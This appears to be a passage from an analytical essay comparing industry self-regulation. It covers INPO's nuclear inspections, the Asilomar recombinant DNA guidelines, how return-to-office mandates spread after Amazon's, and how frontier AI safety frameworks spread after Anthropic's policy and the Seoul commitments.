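INPO examines the plants themselves, and it describes the process in its part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Inspectors come about every two years, and a full review has usually involved 18 to 25 experts. They watch people at work and test how control room crews handle simulated emergencies. They grade the plant from 1 to 5 and tell the company's chief executive the results in person. They often mention worries they can't yet prove, so the company can act before its performance drops.

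Some of INPO's inspectors work at other companies' plants. They know what a well-run plant looks like, and may take good ideas back to their own plants. Between visits, INPO monitors data from every plant and gives the weakest plants the most attention.

INPO doesn't publish its grades, but chief executives see each other's. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed them every company's ratings by name, which was deeply embarrassing for those at the bottom. The meeting also made it hard for chief executives to claim that nobody had told them about a problem. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, list 100% participation in INPO's annual conference among INPO's strengths.

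Poor grades can also raise a plant's premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Reactor owners also have a financial interest in each other's safety, because the federal Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of a major accident at any American plant once that cost exceeds the owner's own cover.

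The NRC can shut a plant down, and Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His best-known example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose managers INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's chairman and president soon left. In this case, peer pressure worked only after the regulator acted. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

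INPO and the NRC also work together on training. An independent board accredits each plant's training programmes and can put them on probation or withdraw accreditation. The NRC has its own training rule, accepts that the board's standards meet it, and may send observers. A company that failed INPO's process would therefore have to explain the failure to the government.

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

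American reactors run better than they used to. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and by 2000 about 88%. This measures reliability, which is only loosely related to safety, but a plant with fewer faults also shuts down less often. In the national report, INPO says unplanned shutdowns have fallen markedly and safety systems have become more reliable. It also says far fewer plants get low grades, but this is weaker evidence because INPO awards the grades.

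It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Many reactors later passed to larger companies that sold power in competitive markets and had a strong reason to keep them running. Even INPO's Jeff Place gives utility teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

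Every American reactor operator belongs to INPO. This probably made INPO stronger, because no company could avoid its inspections by staying out. It also means that nobody can compare INPO's members with non-members, as King and Lenox did in the study that made Responsible Care look so ineffective. If they had studied only members, they would have found a large fall in emissions and might have praised Responsible Care.

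INPO and the NRC also both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, despite years of inspections. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. INPO began special reviews for such leaks in 2003.

INPO probably helped improve safety, given the combination of expert inspections, real embarrassment and a powerful regulator. Output figures alone would not be enough to support that conclusion.

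Other industries have admired INPO but found it hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, as NEI Nuclear Notes (2011) reported. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, had said that any such body should supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Oil companies set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but they put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group.

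### Asilomar and the power of a funder

Biologists went from voluntary restraint to an enforceable rule in about two years, even though no disaster had occurred. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory.

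About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions that matched its risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines and made them a condition of its grants, so scientists who broke them could lose their funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH funding after he used recombinant DNA in patients abroad in 1980 without approval.

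Private companies that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines, though many said they would follow them. Congress considered a law that would cover everyone but never passed one. The Soviet Union also stayed outside the guidelines in practice. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly building a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

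The experiments turned out to be less dangerous than many had feared, and NIH soon began to relax its rules. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to hold back and get a funder to enforce the agreement, but not that doing so prevented any harm.

### Which of these features does frontier AI have?

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Recombinant DNA rules | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
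|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Strong, and owners share accident costs | Scientists feared a public backlash | Partial, as customers can switch to a rival |
| Inspection | None required at first, then audits of management systems | Expert visits about every two years | Committees at each institution | Some outside assessors, on terms agreed with each company |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Embarrassment, insurance costs and referral to the regulator | Loss of grants | Mostly bad publicity |
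| Regulator in reserve | Yes, but it didn't enforce the codes | Yes, with power to close plants | The funder played this role | Limited |
| Closed membership | No, most companies stayed out | Yes, every American operator | No, private companies were exempt | No, important rivals are outside |

AI companies share a reputation to some extent, since a serious accident at one could bring new laws for all of them. But a company might also win customers from a rival that has an accident, which a nuclear utility in 1979 could hardly do. The shared harm can still be larger than the gain from those customers. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more market value from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did.

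The biggest difference between AI and nuclear power is probably competition. King and Lenox note that regulation reduced economic competition between nuclear companies. In terms of the adoption game, r was close to zero, so a utility lost almost nothing by showing a visitor from another company how it ran its plant. An AI company that did the same might give away its most valuable secrets.

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing AI has to a joint body. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which leaves out SpaceXAI and every Chinese company. The forum supports a safety research fund and a voluntary agreement to share information, but neither is a substitute for INPO's inspections, and the public knows very little about the agreement.

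Felstead wants AI companies to go further, for example by testing each other's models and sharing reports of accidents and near misses. He thinks fear of antitrust law may deter them even when cooperation would be legal, and proposes official guidance and legal protection for safety work. Antitrust law also helped to keep Responsible Care's enforcement lenient, so it is an obstacle to any AI programme with penalties.

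*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies to the operators of Three Mile Island. Before the accident, the operators routinely handled small faults with improvised workarounds, which seemed more normal each time nothing went wrong. Barkett and colleagues see the same drift in AI companies, which treat each release without a catastrophe as evidence that their tests are good enough. They argue that a company can complete all its safety processes and still be heading for disaster.

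Barkett and colleagues consider self-regulation insufficient. They want outside evaluators who don't depend on AI companies for access or money and who can publish what they find, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after plane crashes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wouldn't qualify, since its members fund it and it keeps its grades private. If INPO did make reactors safer, then a safety programme can work despite secrecy and industry funding when a strong regulator can step in. But the regulator has to be independent too. Barkett and colleagues point out that Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the federal aviation regulator, before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019.

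AI companies have no American regulator like the NRC. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking Senate Bill 53, a small sum for such a company, and the European Union's AI Act has stronger requirements for the most capable models. Frontier AI companies also have no funder like NIH, because they pay for their research with investors' and customers' money. They are in the same position as the private biotechnology companies that the Asilomar rules didn't cover.

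The companies could create some of the missing features themselves by agreeing to inspect each other and having their chief executives compare the results in private, as nuclear executives do. Embedded evaluators already give a few companies something like INPO's visits. But the companies can't give anyone the power to shut down a company that ignores its inspectors, which is what it took to get the managers' attention at Peach Bottom.

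## Did employers follow the leaders on remote work?

Private employers had no joint programme on where office staff should work after the COVID-19 pandemic, so leading companies could influence others only by example. In May 2020 Twitter told its staff that they could work from home permanently, but in September 2024 Amazon ordered its staff back to the office five days a week.

### The promises of May 2020

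Twitter made its promise of permanent remote work on May 12, 2020. Square, a payments company, made the same one on May 18. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed on May 20, and Shopify and Facebook on May 21. These dates alone don't show that the other companies copied Twitter. Jack Dorsey ran both Twitter and Square, so Square's decision was hardly independent. Twitter also wasn't the first large employer to make remote work permanent. The insurer Nationwide had announced on April 29 that it would keep four main office campuses and that most staff elsewhere would work from home.

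The pandemic closed offices weeks before Twitter's announcement, so technology companies did not cause the initial jump in remote work. According to Chicago Booth's *WFH or RTO?*, Americans worked about 7% of their full workdays at home in 2019 and nearly 60% in spring 2020.

The virus doesn't explain as well why companies promised to keep remote work after the pandemic, since they could have waited to decide. But their terms suggest that they weren't simply copying Twitter. Facebook planned to approve remote work person by person, with lower pay for people who moved somewhere cheaper, and expected about half its staff to be remote in five to ten years. Twitter probably influenced when the others made their announcements, but each also had evidence from the two months its own staff had just spent working from home.

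Fully remote work never became the norm. In *Determinants and Consequences of Return to Office Policies*, Flynn, Ghent and Nair (2025) looked for the office policies of 2,808 American companies in the Russell 3000, a broad share index. They found explicit policies at 800 companies in news reports and company documents from March 2020 to June 2023, and added 353 more from Flex Index, a database of office policies. About a tenth of the announced policies were fully remote, another tenth were fully in-person, and the rest were hybrid.

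Some of the companies best known for remote work later ended or limited it. Elon Musk ended Twitter's remote work policy after buying the company in 2022. In 2023 even Zoom, which sells software for remote meetings, told staff who lived within 50 miles of an office to come in at least two days a week. *QOTD by Sam Altman on remote working* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes the OpenAI chief executive calling permanent remote work for everybody one of the technology industry's worst mistakes in a long time.

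Companies do seem to have influenced each other's more modest offers. Rebecca Hann of the University of Maryland and three colleagues studied job adverts and found that employers were more likely to offer remote work when most of their peers already did, according to the university's Robert H. Smith School of Business. Hann suggests that companies risk losing staff to competitors that offer it. The effect was stronger in areas where women play a larger economic role in the workforce, which fits her explanation because women tend to want remote work more than men do.

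This is the same recruitment pressure that Amodei describes in AI. Employers may have responded to it without copying each other, because companies that hire the same people hear the same demands from applicants. If Hann is right, the pressure should weaken when jobs are scarce, and employers who had offered remote work reluctantly could then withdraw it.

### Who followed Amazon?

Other big employers demanded five days in the office before Amazon did. Tesla had done so since June 2022, Boeing since January 2024 and UPS since March 2024, according to Buildremote's *Fortune 500 Companies Requiring Full-Time In-Office (5 Days)*. But Amazon's mandate got far more attention because the company has about 350,000 corporate employees and had until then asked them for three days.

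The clearest follower is Sweetgreen, a salad chain. In December 2024 it told the few hundred support staff who don't work in its restaurants to come in four days a week instead of about three. *AT&T and Sweetgreen Are Following Amazon's Lead With Stricter Return-to-Office Mandates* (Shibu, 2024) quotes Sweetgreen's chief executive, Jonathan Neman, describing the effect of Amazon's decision as "Oh, they're doing it, now we can do it." He seems to have already wanted the change and to have been waiting for another employer to make it first, rather than trusting Amazon to know more about office work. That is closer to a threshold than to an information cascade.

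AT&T went from requiring about three days a week in the office to five in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AT&T, Sweetgreen Demand More Days in Office, Joining Amazon* (2024) described AT&T and Sweetgreen as joining Amazon. Dell called some staff back at a few days' notice in September 2024, according to Axios' *These major companies want workers back in the office* (2025), and its broader five-day rule took effect in March 2025. JPMorgan Chase announced a five-day rule in January 2025.

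A year after Amazon's announcement, CoStar News' *One year later* (2025) credited it with opening "the floodgates" and listed several large employers that had followed:

| Employer | Office days required | From | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks | Four, up from three | October 2025 | Human connection and a business turnaround |
| NBCUniversal | Four, up from three | January 2026 | Collaboration, with a payoff for staff who preferred to leave |
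| Paramount Skydance | Five | January 2026 | Cost-cutting after a merger, also with a payoff for leavers |
| Novo Nordisk | Five | January 2026 | Belonging and faster decisions, a day after it announced about 9,000 job cuts |
| Microsoft | Three | February 2026 | Energy and momentum for building AI products |

None of the employers mentions Amazon in the reasons that CoStar News quotes. This doesn't rule out Amazon's influence, since few executives would tell angry staff they got the idea from another company. But several of these employers were cutting costs or jobs, and a company that wants fewer staff has its own reason to issue an unpopular rule that might lead people to quit.

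The job market had also weakened generally. Chinander (2026), in *Is remote work declining?*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, notes that job openings had shrunk over the previous couple of years, which left workers with less power to negotiate flexible schedules. That would have encouraged office mandates even without Amazon's example. The weak job market and the example of large employers also reinforce each other, because each large employer that ends remote work leaves unhappy staff at the others with fewer remote jobs to move to.

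Some rivals saw an opportunity in doing the opposite. Prithwiraj Choudhury, who studies remote work, told Fortune (2024) that "Amazon's loss is Microsoft's gain", since many people who left Amazon's Seattle offices would end up at nearby Microsoft. Less than a year later, Microsoft announced its three-day rule. Microsoft could tighten its policy and still be more attractive than Amazon to people who wanted to work from home.

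In the adoption game, h includes the loss of recruits that a company can suffer by holding out against a popular safety practice, but holding out against an unpopular office rule can attract recruits. Competition for staff therefore slows the spread of mandates, unless employers have more applicants than they need. Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh makes this point in Rogelberg (2025), *For the first time since COVID, more than half of Fortune 100*. He thinks Amazon could lose 1,000 talented IT workers "with no problem" because graduates still line up to work there, while a small company might have nobody else who can do a departing employee's job.

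Some technology employers elsewhere also tightened their rules on remote work, but few went as far as Amazon. *Who "Controls" Where Work Shall be Done?* (Smite, Moe and colleagues, 2025) covers the rules of 68 organisations that employ software engineers, mostly in Europe and Brazil. Just over a quarter had changed their rules, and none had become more flexible, but only four were returning to full-time office work. The most common arrangement was three office days a week. The researchers found these employers through their own contacts, and only three were American, so the sample is weak evidence about Amazon's closest rivals.

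### What changed on paper and in practice

The property company JLL reported the largest shift. The share of desk workers at the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, who had to be in the office full time rose from 5% in 2023 to 54% by mid-2025. The average number of required days rose from 2.6 to 3.8 a week.

These are percentages of employees, although some reports, including CoStar News's, treated them as percentages of companies. The Work Forward's *Hybrid is Dead* cites Flex Index data showing that only 29% of Fortune 100 companies required five days in the office in late 2025. If both figures are right, companies with a five-day rule have, on average, nearly three times as many desk workers as those without one.

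JLL's method also makes a leader look more influential than it is. When Amazon tightened its rule, its office staff moved into the five-day group, so that group's total would have jumped even if no other company had followed.

Surveys of workers show much less change. *Despite return-to-office-crackdowns, remote work is alive and well* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of Americans working from home at least some of the time barely fell between 2024 and 2025 and was still 22% in February 2026. By another measure, the share of workers who did some work at home rose from 33.4% in 2024 to 34.9% in 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in Flex Index's *Mandates vs Reality*.

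| What the figure measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune 100 desk workers who must be in the office full time | 5% in 2023 | 54% in 2025 |
| Workers aged 16 and over who did at least a tenth of their hours at home | Nearly 23% in 2024 | 22% in February 2026 |
| Workers who did any work at home | 33.4% in 2024 | 34.9% in 2025 |
| Share of full paid days worked at home, ages 20 to 64 | About 28% in 2023 | About 26% in July 2026 |

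The levels differ partly because the measures define remote work differently. Someone who answers email at home for half an hour after a day in the office may count as doing some work at home, but hasn't worked a full day there. The last row comes from the online survey by Barrero and colleagues, which leaves out people with very low earnings and may overrepresent people comfortable with technology. Comparing each measure with its own past is therefore safer than comparing it with the others.

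The first row covers a small and unusual part of the workforce. Barrero and colleagues found that 62% of full-time employees worked entirely on site in the year to August 2026. Many of them, such as nurses and warehouse workers, could not have worked from home, so office mandates did not affect them.

Even Amazon is too small to move the national figures much. If all 350,000 of its corporate employees worked in the United States and each gave up two days a week at home, that would be 700,000 of the roughly 800 million days that Americans work each week, or less than 0.1%. Amazon could have a visible national effect only if a great many other employers followed it.

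Few employers planned to follow them. *Return to office?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a survey of more than 1,000 American executives in February 2025, the month after Amazon's order took effect. Of those with hybrid or remote staff, 12% planned some kind of return-to-office mandate in the next year, and over a quarter of the planned mandates still allowed some work from home. According to the paper, all these plans together would reduce the share of paid days worked at home from 21.2% to 20.8%.

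According to Fortune, 63% of the chief executives KPMG surveyed in October 2023 predicted a full return to the office by the end of 2026. But Barrero and colleagues found that about half of full-time employees with a four-year degree still worked from home at least one day a week in the year to August 2026.

Some industries changed more than the averages show. Chinander found that the share of people working remotely fell by about five percentage points between 2024 and 2025 in the information sector, which includes many technology and media companies. Chinander links this to the mandates at Amazon and other large technology companies. As with Ford's five-day week, the leader's example may have mattered most in its own industry. The share fell even more in public administration, by six points, after the president ordered federal agencies in January 2025 to bring their staff back full time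 and several states introduced their own rules.

Workers may also have started to follow office attendance rules more closely in 2026. American office visits rose 6% in the first half of the year, according to *Return-to-Office Gained New Momentum in First Half of 2026* (Davis, 2026). In the survey by Barrero and colleagues, people with a four-year degree worked 33.2% of their paid days at home in 2025 and 30.8% in the part of 2026 covered so far. That drop is as large as the one from 2022 to 2023, but it could shrink once data for the rest of the year are included.

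### Why attendance falls short of the rules

Employees come in about one day a week less than their employer's mandate requires, according to Emanuel and Harrington. JLL's figures show that required days have risen by 1.2 since 2023. If employees followed the rules in 2023 and now skip a day, attendance has risen by only about 0.2 days. If they already skipped a day in 2023, attendance could have risen by the full 1.2 days.

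*Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% of firms did not monitor whether staff met their on-site requirements. A workplace specialist at the property firm CBRE told The Work Forward that many companies that had enforced three-day rules a year earlier had quietly stopped because managers were tired of policing attendance. A mandate that nobody enforces is close to symbolic adoption, though some staff will follow it anyway.

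Even Amazon couldn't carry out its return-to-office order on time. Before the January deadline, it reportedly told thousands of employees in at least seven cities that they could stay at home until as late as April because it didn't have enough desks. Fortune reported that many of Amazon's offices were still short of space in February, and that AT&T had a similar problem.

Managers may also make exceptions for the people they most want to keep. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, one of the researchers behind the monthly survey of workers, predicts in Chicago Booth's article that Amazon will have to do this, especially for AI specialists with several job offers. He expects managers to then make exceptions for less important staff out of fairness, leaving a rule with many gaps. If he is right, a strict policy could easily weaken without any announcement.

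Even when an office is full, teammates may be working apart. In Emanuel and Harrington's survey of 1,835 college-educated workers, 70.6% had at least one teammate who was absent on their last day in the office, and about 37% had joined a virtual meeting even though everyone in it was in the same building. Emanuel and Harrington also studied a Fortune 500 company where the share of employees whose whole team was assigned to one office fell from eight in ten before the pandemic to about four in ten. Stricter attendance rules can't bring such split teams together unless the company also moves people.

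### What mandates do to a company

Workers, like employers, don't always do what they say they will. In a December 2024 survey that SIEPR cites, only 44% said they would comply with a full-time office mandate, while the rest said they would quit or look for another job. After Amazon's announcement, 73% of its corporate staff said they were looking for another job, according to Shibu.

Actual departures rose much less. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and elsewhere examined the LinkedIn job histories of more than three million technology and finance workers and found that departures rose by 14% after companies issued mandates. If 100 of every 1,000 workers would normally leave in a year, about 14 more would leave after a mandate. Women, senior staff and more skilled employees were especially likely to leave, and companies took 23% longer to fill vacancies.

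A study by Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright matched résumés to company data and also found that senior employees left after return-to-office orders at Microsoft, as Smite and colleagues report. These studies can't completely separate the effects of a mandate from those of a company's other troubles, since a shrinking company may issue one partly to get people to leave. But the loss of senior staff suggests that mandates are a clumsy way to reduce headcount.

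The best experiment on office days comes from Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Over six months in 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned about 1,600 employees to work either five days in the office or three days there and two at home. The hybrid group performed just as well, and its members were a third less likely to quit. Managers had expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6% on average, but afterwards they thought it had increased it by 1%.

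Some evidence counts against hybrid work. At HCL Technologies, an Indian IT company, employees submitted 22% fewer ideas for improvements after moving to a hybrid schedule, possibly because colleagues in different places found it harder to communicate. A manager who read both studies could reasonably prefer either policy. But if employers were copying rivals mainly to learn what works, a large randomised trial should have influenced them more than Amazon's announcement, in which the company said it aimed to strengthen its culture.

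A company's leadership seems to affect its remote-work policy more than its rivals' experience does. Flynn and colleagues found that larger companies and those with older or male chief executives were more likely to require in-person work, after allowing for industry and location. These characteristics predicted policies more consistently than office rents and other local economic conditions did. Share prices didn't move significantly when companies announced their policies, so investors either thought the companies had chosen well or didn't know which policy would be better. The data end in June 2023, so they can't show whether Amazon changed the pattern.

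In a 2024 study of large American companies in the S&P 500, Ding and Ma reached a harsher conclusion. Companies were more likely to issue return-to-office mandates after their shares had performed badly, which the researchers took as a sign that managers wanted to reassert control or blame staff for poor results. After the mandates, employees became less satisfied, and financial performance didn't change significantly. Poor results could also make managers sincerely believe that staff need to work together more, so the motive is less certain than the fall in satisfaction.

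### What AI companies ask of their own staff

The four leading AI companies have not settled on one rule, even though they compete for many of the same people:

- Anthropic expects all staff to be in an office at least 25% of the time, according to Anthropic's own job adverts, which works out at just over one day a week. Some roles require more. The general rule was still in force in August 2026, as TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* reported.
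- OpenAI asks for three days a week in an advert for a research programme manager, but five in one for a workplace manager.
- Google requires three days. In April 2025 it warned remote staff in some divisions that they could lose their jobs if they didn't comply, according to Fortune (2025).
- SpaceXAI lists five days a week on the job board Welcome to the Jungle. An older advert, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, says engineers usually come in five days but can work from home when required.

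Job adverts are weak evidence here because they describe what companies ask of new recruits, not how often staff come in. OpenAI and Google both have a three-day office rule for at least some staff, but that rule is so common that the match doesn't suggest copying.

There is also little sign that these companies have influenced other employers' office rules. The race to build AI may have had more effect than any AI company's policy. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin advised staff working on Gemini, Google's main AI model, to come in at least every weekday, and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity (Ma, 2025, *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*), but Google kept its three-day rule. Microsoft cited the demands of building AI when it introduced its own three-day rule, but did not cite the example of OpenAI or Anthropic.

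The range from about one day to five is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Amodei's recruitment argument. If every difference that candidates noticed forced rivals to respond, SpaceXAI should have relaxed its rule by now, or Anthropic should have had reason to tighten its own. Perhaps most researchers care more about pay, colleagues and the work itself. Those who like a busy office may also choose one company, while those who want quiet days at home choose another. A company would then have little reason to match its rivals' rule, because it would already attract enough people who like its own.

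## How did one company's safety policy spread across the AI industry?

Twelve AI companies published frontier safety policies within 17 months, from Anthropic's on September 19, 2023, to Nvidia's on February 17, 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates every public version of these policies and still counted twelve companies in September 2026.

Anthropic published its safety policy first, which makes it look like the leader, but most of the other companies had promised governments that they would publish one by a set date. METR, the nonprofit behind the idea, was also offering to help companies write their policies.

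### How a frontier safety policy works

A policy starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model too dangerous for the company's current protections. (Granovetter's thresholds, which are numbers of other adopters, are unrelated.) The company tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must have a particular safeguard in place. Until that safeguard is ready, the company holds the model back or stops developing it.

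METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives biological weapons as an example. Someone with enough expertise can already build a dangerous weapon, and a future model might walk a much less skilled person through the same steps. If tests showed that a model could do this, its developer would need two safeguards:

- It would have to stop users from getting that help, for example by monitoring them or training the model to refuse. If it couldn't, it shouldn't let anyone use the model, including its own staff.
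- It would have to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it couldn't, it should secure them as well as possible and develop no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

Such a policy depends on accurate tests. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the company never has to provide the safeguard, and if they raise false alarms, the company may stop work unnecessarily. METR warned in 2023 that the science of such tests was very new and might not produce reliable ones.

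METR designed the policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could agree on a policy that required a pause only if tests found something dangerous. This condition also made the policies easy to copy. In the adoption game, c is small when a company publishes its policy and becomes large only if a model later crosses a capability threshold. A company that doubts this will happen soon gives up almost nothing by adopting a policy, so the policies were also well suited to symbolic adoption.

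METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. It described the policies as a first step and did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

### From one policy to twelve

The British government took an interest almost immediately. On October 27, 2023, before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it published 42 recommended practices, and six leading companies released their safety policies at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the companies' policies with the recommendations and found that only Anthropic had published a policy on what the government called "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's forthcoming policy.

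OpenAI published its policy on December 18, 90 days after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024. Four days later, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025.

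| Period | Length | Companies that published their first policy |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul summit | 8 months | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| From Seoul to the end of January 2025 | 8 months | Naver, Magic |
| February 3 to 17, 2025 | 15 days | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Nvidia |
| From then to September 2026 | More than 18 months | None |

Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published something by the end of the Paris summit. Four more companies signed later, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, have policies.

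METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several signatories that have never published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its own devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral, Z.ai and two non-signatories, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, to publish a framework. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, isn't on Zhu's list either.

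In China, the only similar document seems to come from a state-backed laboratory, not a company. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the Shanghai AI Lab published a detailed framework with the consultancy Concordia AI, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

### Was it the example or the deadline?

The publication dates are strong evidence that the Paris summit deadline mattered. Seven policies came out in the 15 days around the summit. If the eleven later companies had published on random days between Anthropic's policy and Nvidia's, a 15-day period would have contained about 0.3 policies on average. xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened and took another six months to finish it, which is hard to explain without a deadline.

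The titles also suggest that companies were responding to governments. Nine of the twelve contain the word "framework", which the Seoul commitments used, and only Anthropic's contains "scaling". Six of the seven policies from February 2025 have "frontier" in the title, as the commitments did. The titles are weaker evidence than the dates, because Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework just before Seoul and the other companies could have borrowed the words from it.

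A deadline can also help companies that are waiting for each other. In the adoption game at r = 2, each company is willing to adopt a practice but doesn't want to be the only one. If they all promise to act by the same day, none has to be the only adopter for long.

But the deadline can't explain the first three policies, or Magic's, since Magic hadn't signed at Seoul. Nor was the deadline enough to make every company publish a policy. Mistral missed it even though the summit was in Paris, where the company is based. The Future of Life Institute finds that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, so they may not have minded being asked why they had no policy.

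Laws came too late to explain the spread. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, almost a year after the twelfth policy.

Anthropic's example better explains the early policies. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, although they don't compare the texts to show it. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic published first and OpenAI followed within three months. But OpenAI could also have been responding to the British government's request, or to METR, which had been consulting "several parties" about the idea before Anthropic published. Some of the testing had even earlier origins, since several companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test whether their models could copy themselves.

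METR's influence is almost impossible to separate from Anthropic's. METR's public guide came out a week after Anthropic's policy, so any company that began writing in October could read both. METR has since published example drafts, and its *Published company policies* offers to help any frontier company that wants to write a policy.

These explanations are largely compatible. METR supplied the concept, and Anthropic showed that a company could publish such a policy. Less than six weeks after Anthropic published its policy, the British government listed responsible scaling among its recommended practices, and the following spring it turned the recommendation into a commitment with a deadline. Anthropic may therefore have influenced most of the later companies mainly through governments, much as most American carmakers fitted Volvo's type of seat belt only after regulators got involved.

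The companies that published frontier safety policies without a deadline were mostly those already following the most government-recommended practices. In the October 2023 review, Anthropic met 82% of these practices, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, and OpenAI 74%. Amazon met 58% and Meta 48%, and neither published a policy until the week before the Paris summit. Microsoft also waited for a deadline despite its high score, perhaps because it was relying on OpenAI's policy.

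### What they copied and what they changed

The basic structure spread widely, but not to every company. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and commitments to protect model weights in eleven. Nine give conditions for holding back a release, and all twelve have some provision for accountability and for updates.

Companies also chose similar dangers. Most policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many cover AI that could automate AI research. These were the obvious worries in 2023, so a shared list of dangers isn't good evidence of copying. The details are more useful:

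- Naver's first policy aimed to test models every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had announced that it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Anthropic had used three months too, but with a fourfold increase.
- OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve their highest level of biological risk for a model that helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft had previously relied on OpenAI's policy, so it probably took the phrase from there.
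- Anthropic worries about a model that significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" make a weapon, and OpenAI about one that helps "novice" users with a basic relevant background. G42 describes someone with only introductory biology experience.

Naver's numbers are the clearest sign of direct copying, because the danger itself doesn't require a factor of six. They are also evidence that Naver was looking at Google DeepMind's policy at least as much as Anthropic's.

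Some companies changed what the policy was for. Cohere's policy covers insecure code, discrimination and child sexual exploitation, which are serious but different from the catastrophes METR had in mind. Nvidia's includes large-scale discrimination. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and models that pursue their own goals.

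Some companies also changed how they measured danger. Most describe their capability thresholds in words, but Magic, a small company that builds coding models, set a trigger at a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public coding test. xAI set a maximum dishonesty rate of one in two on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase such as "significant help", but a numerical limit can still be lenient. Under xAI's limit, a model could be dishonest in 49% of cases and still pass. xAI replaced this limit with a qualitative standard in June 2026.

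Four of the twelve companies, Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI, set no conditions for halting a model's development. A commitment to halt could be the most expensive one in a policy. In its original guide, METR treated willingness to pause as a key component. It also suggested an exception letting a company continue if rivals' development was too dangerous, provided the company openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

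### How much the policies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives reasons and quotations for each of the 780 scores. A company that committed in full to every criterion would get 100%.

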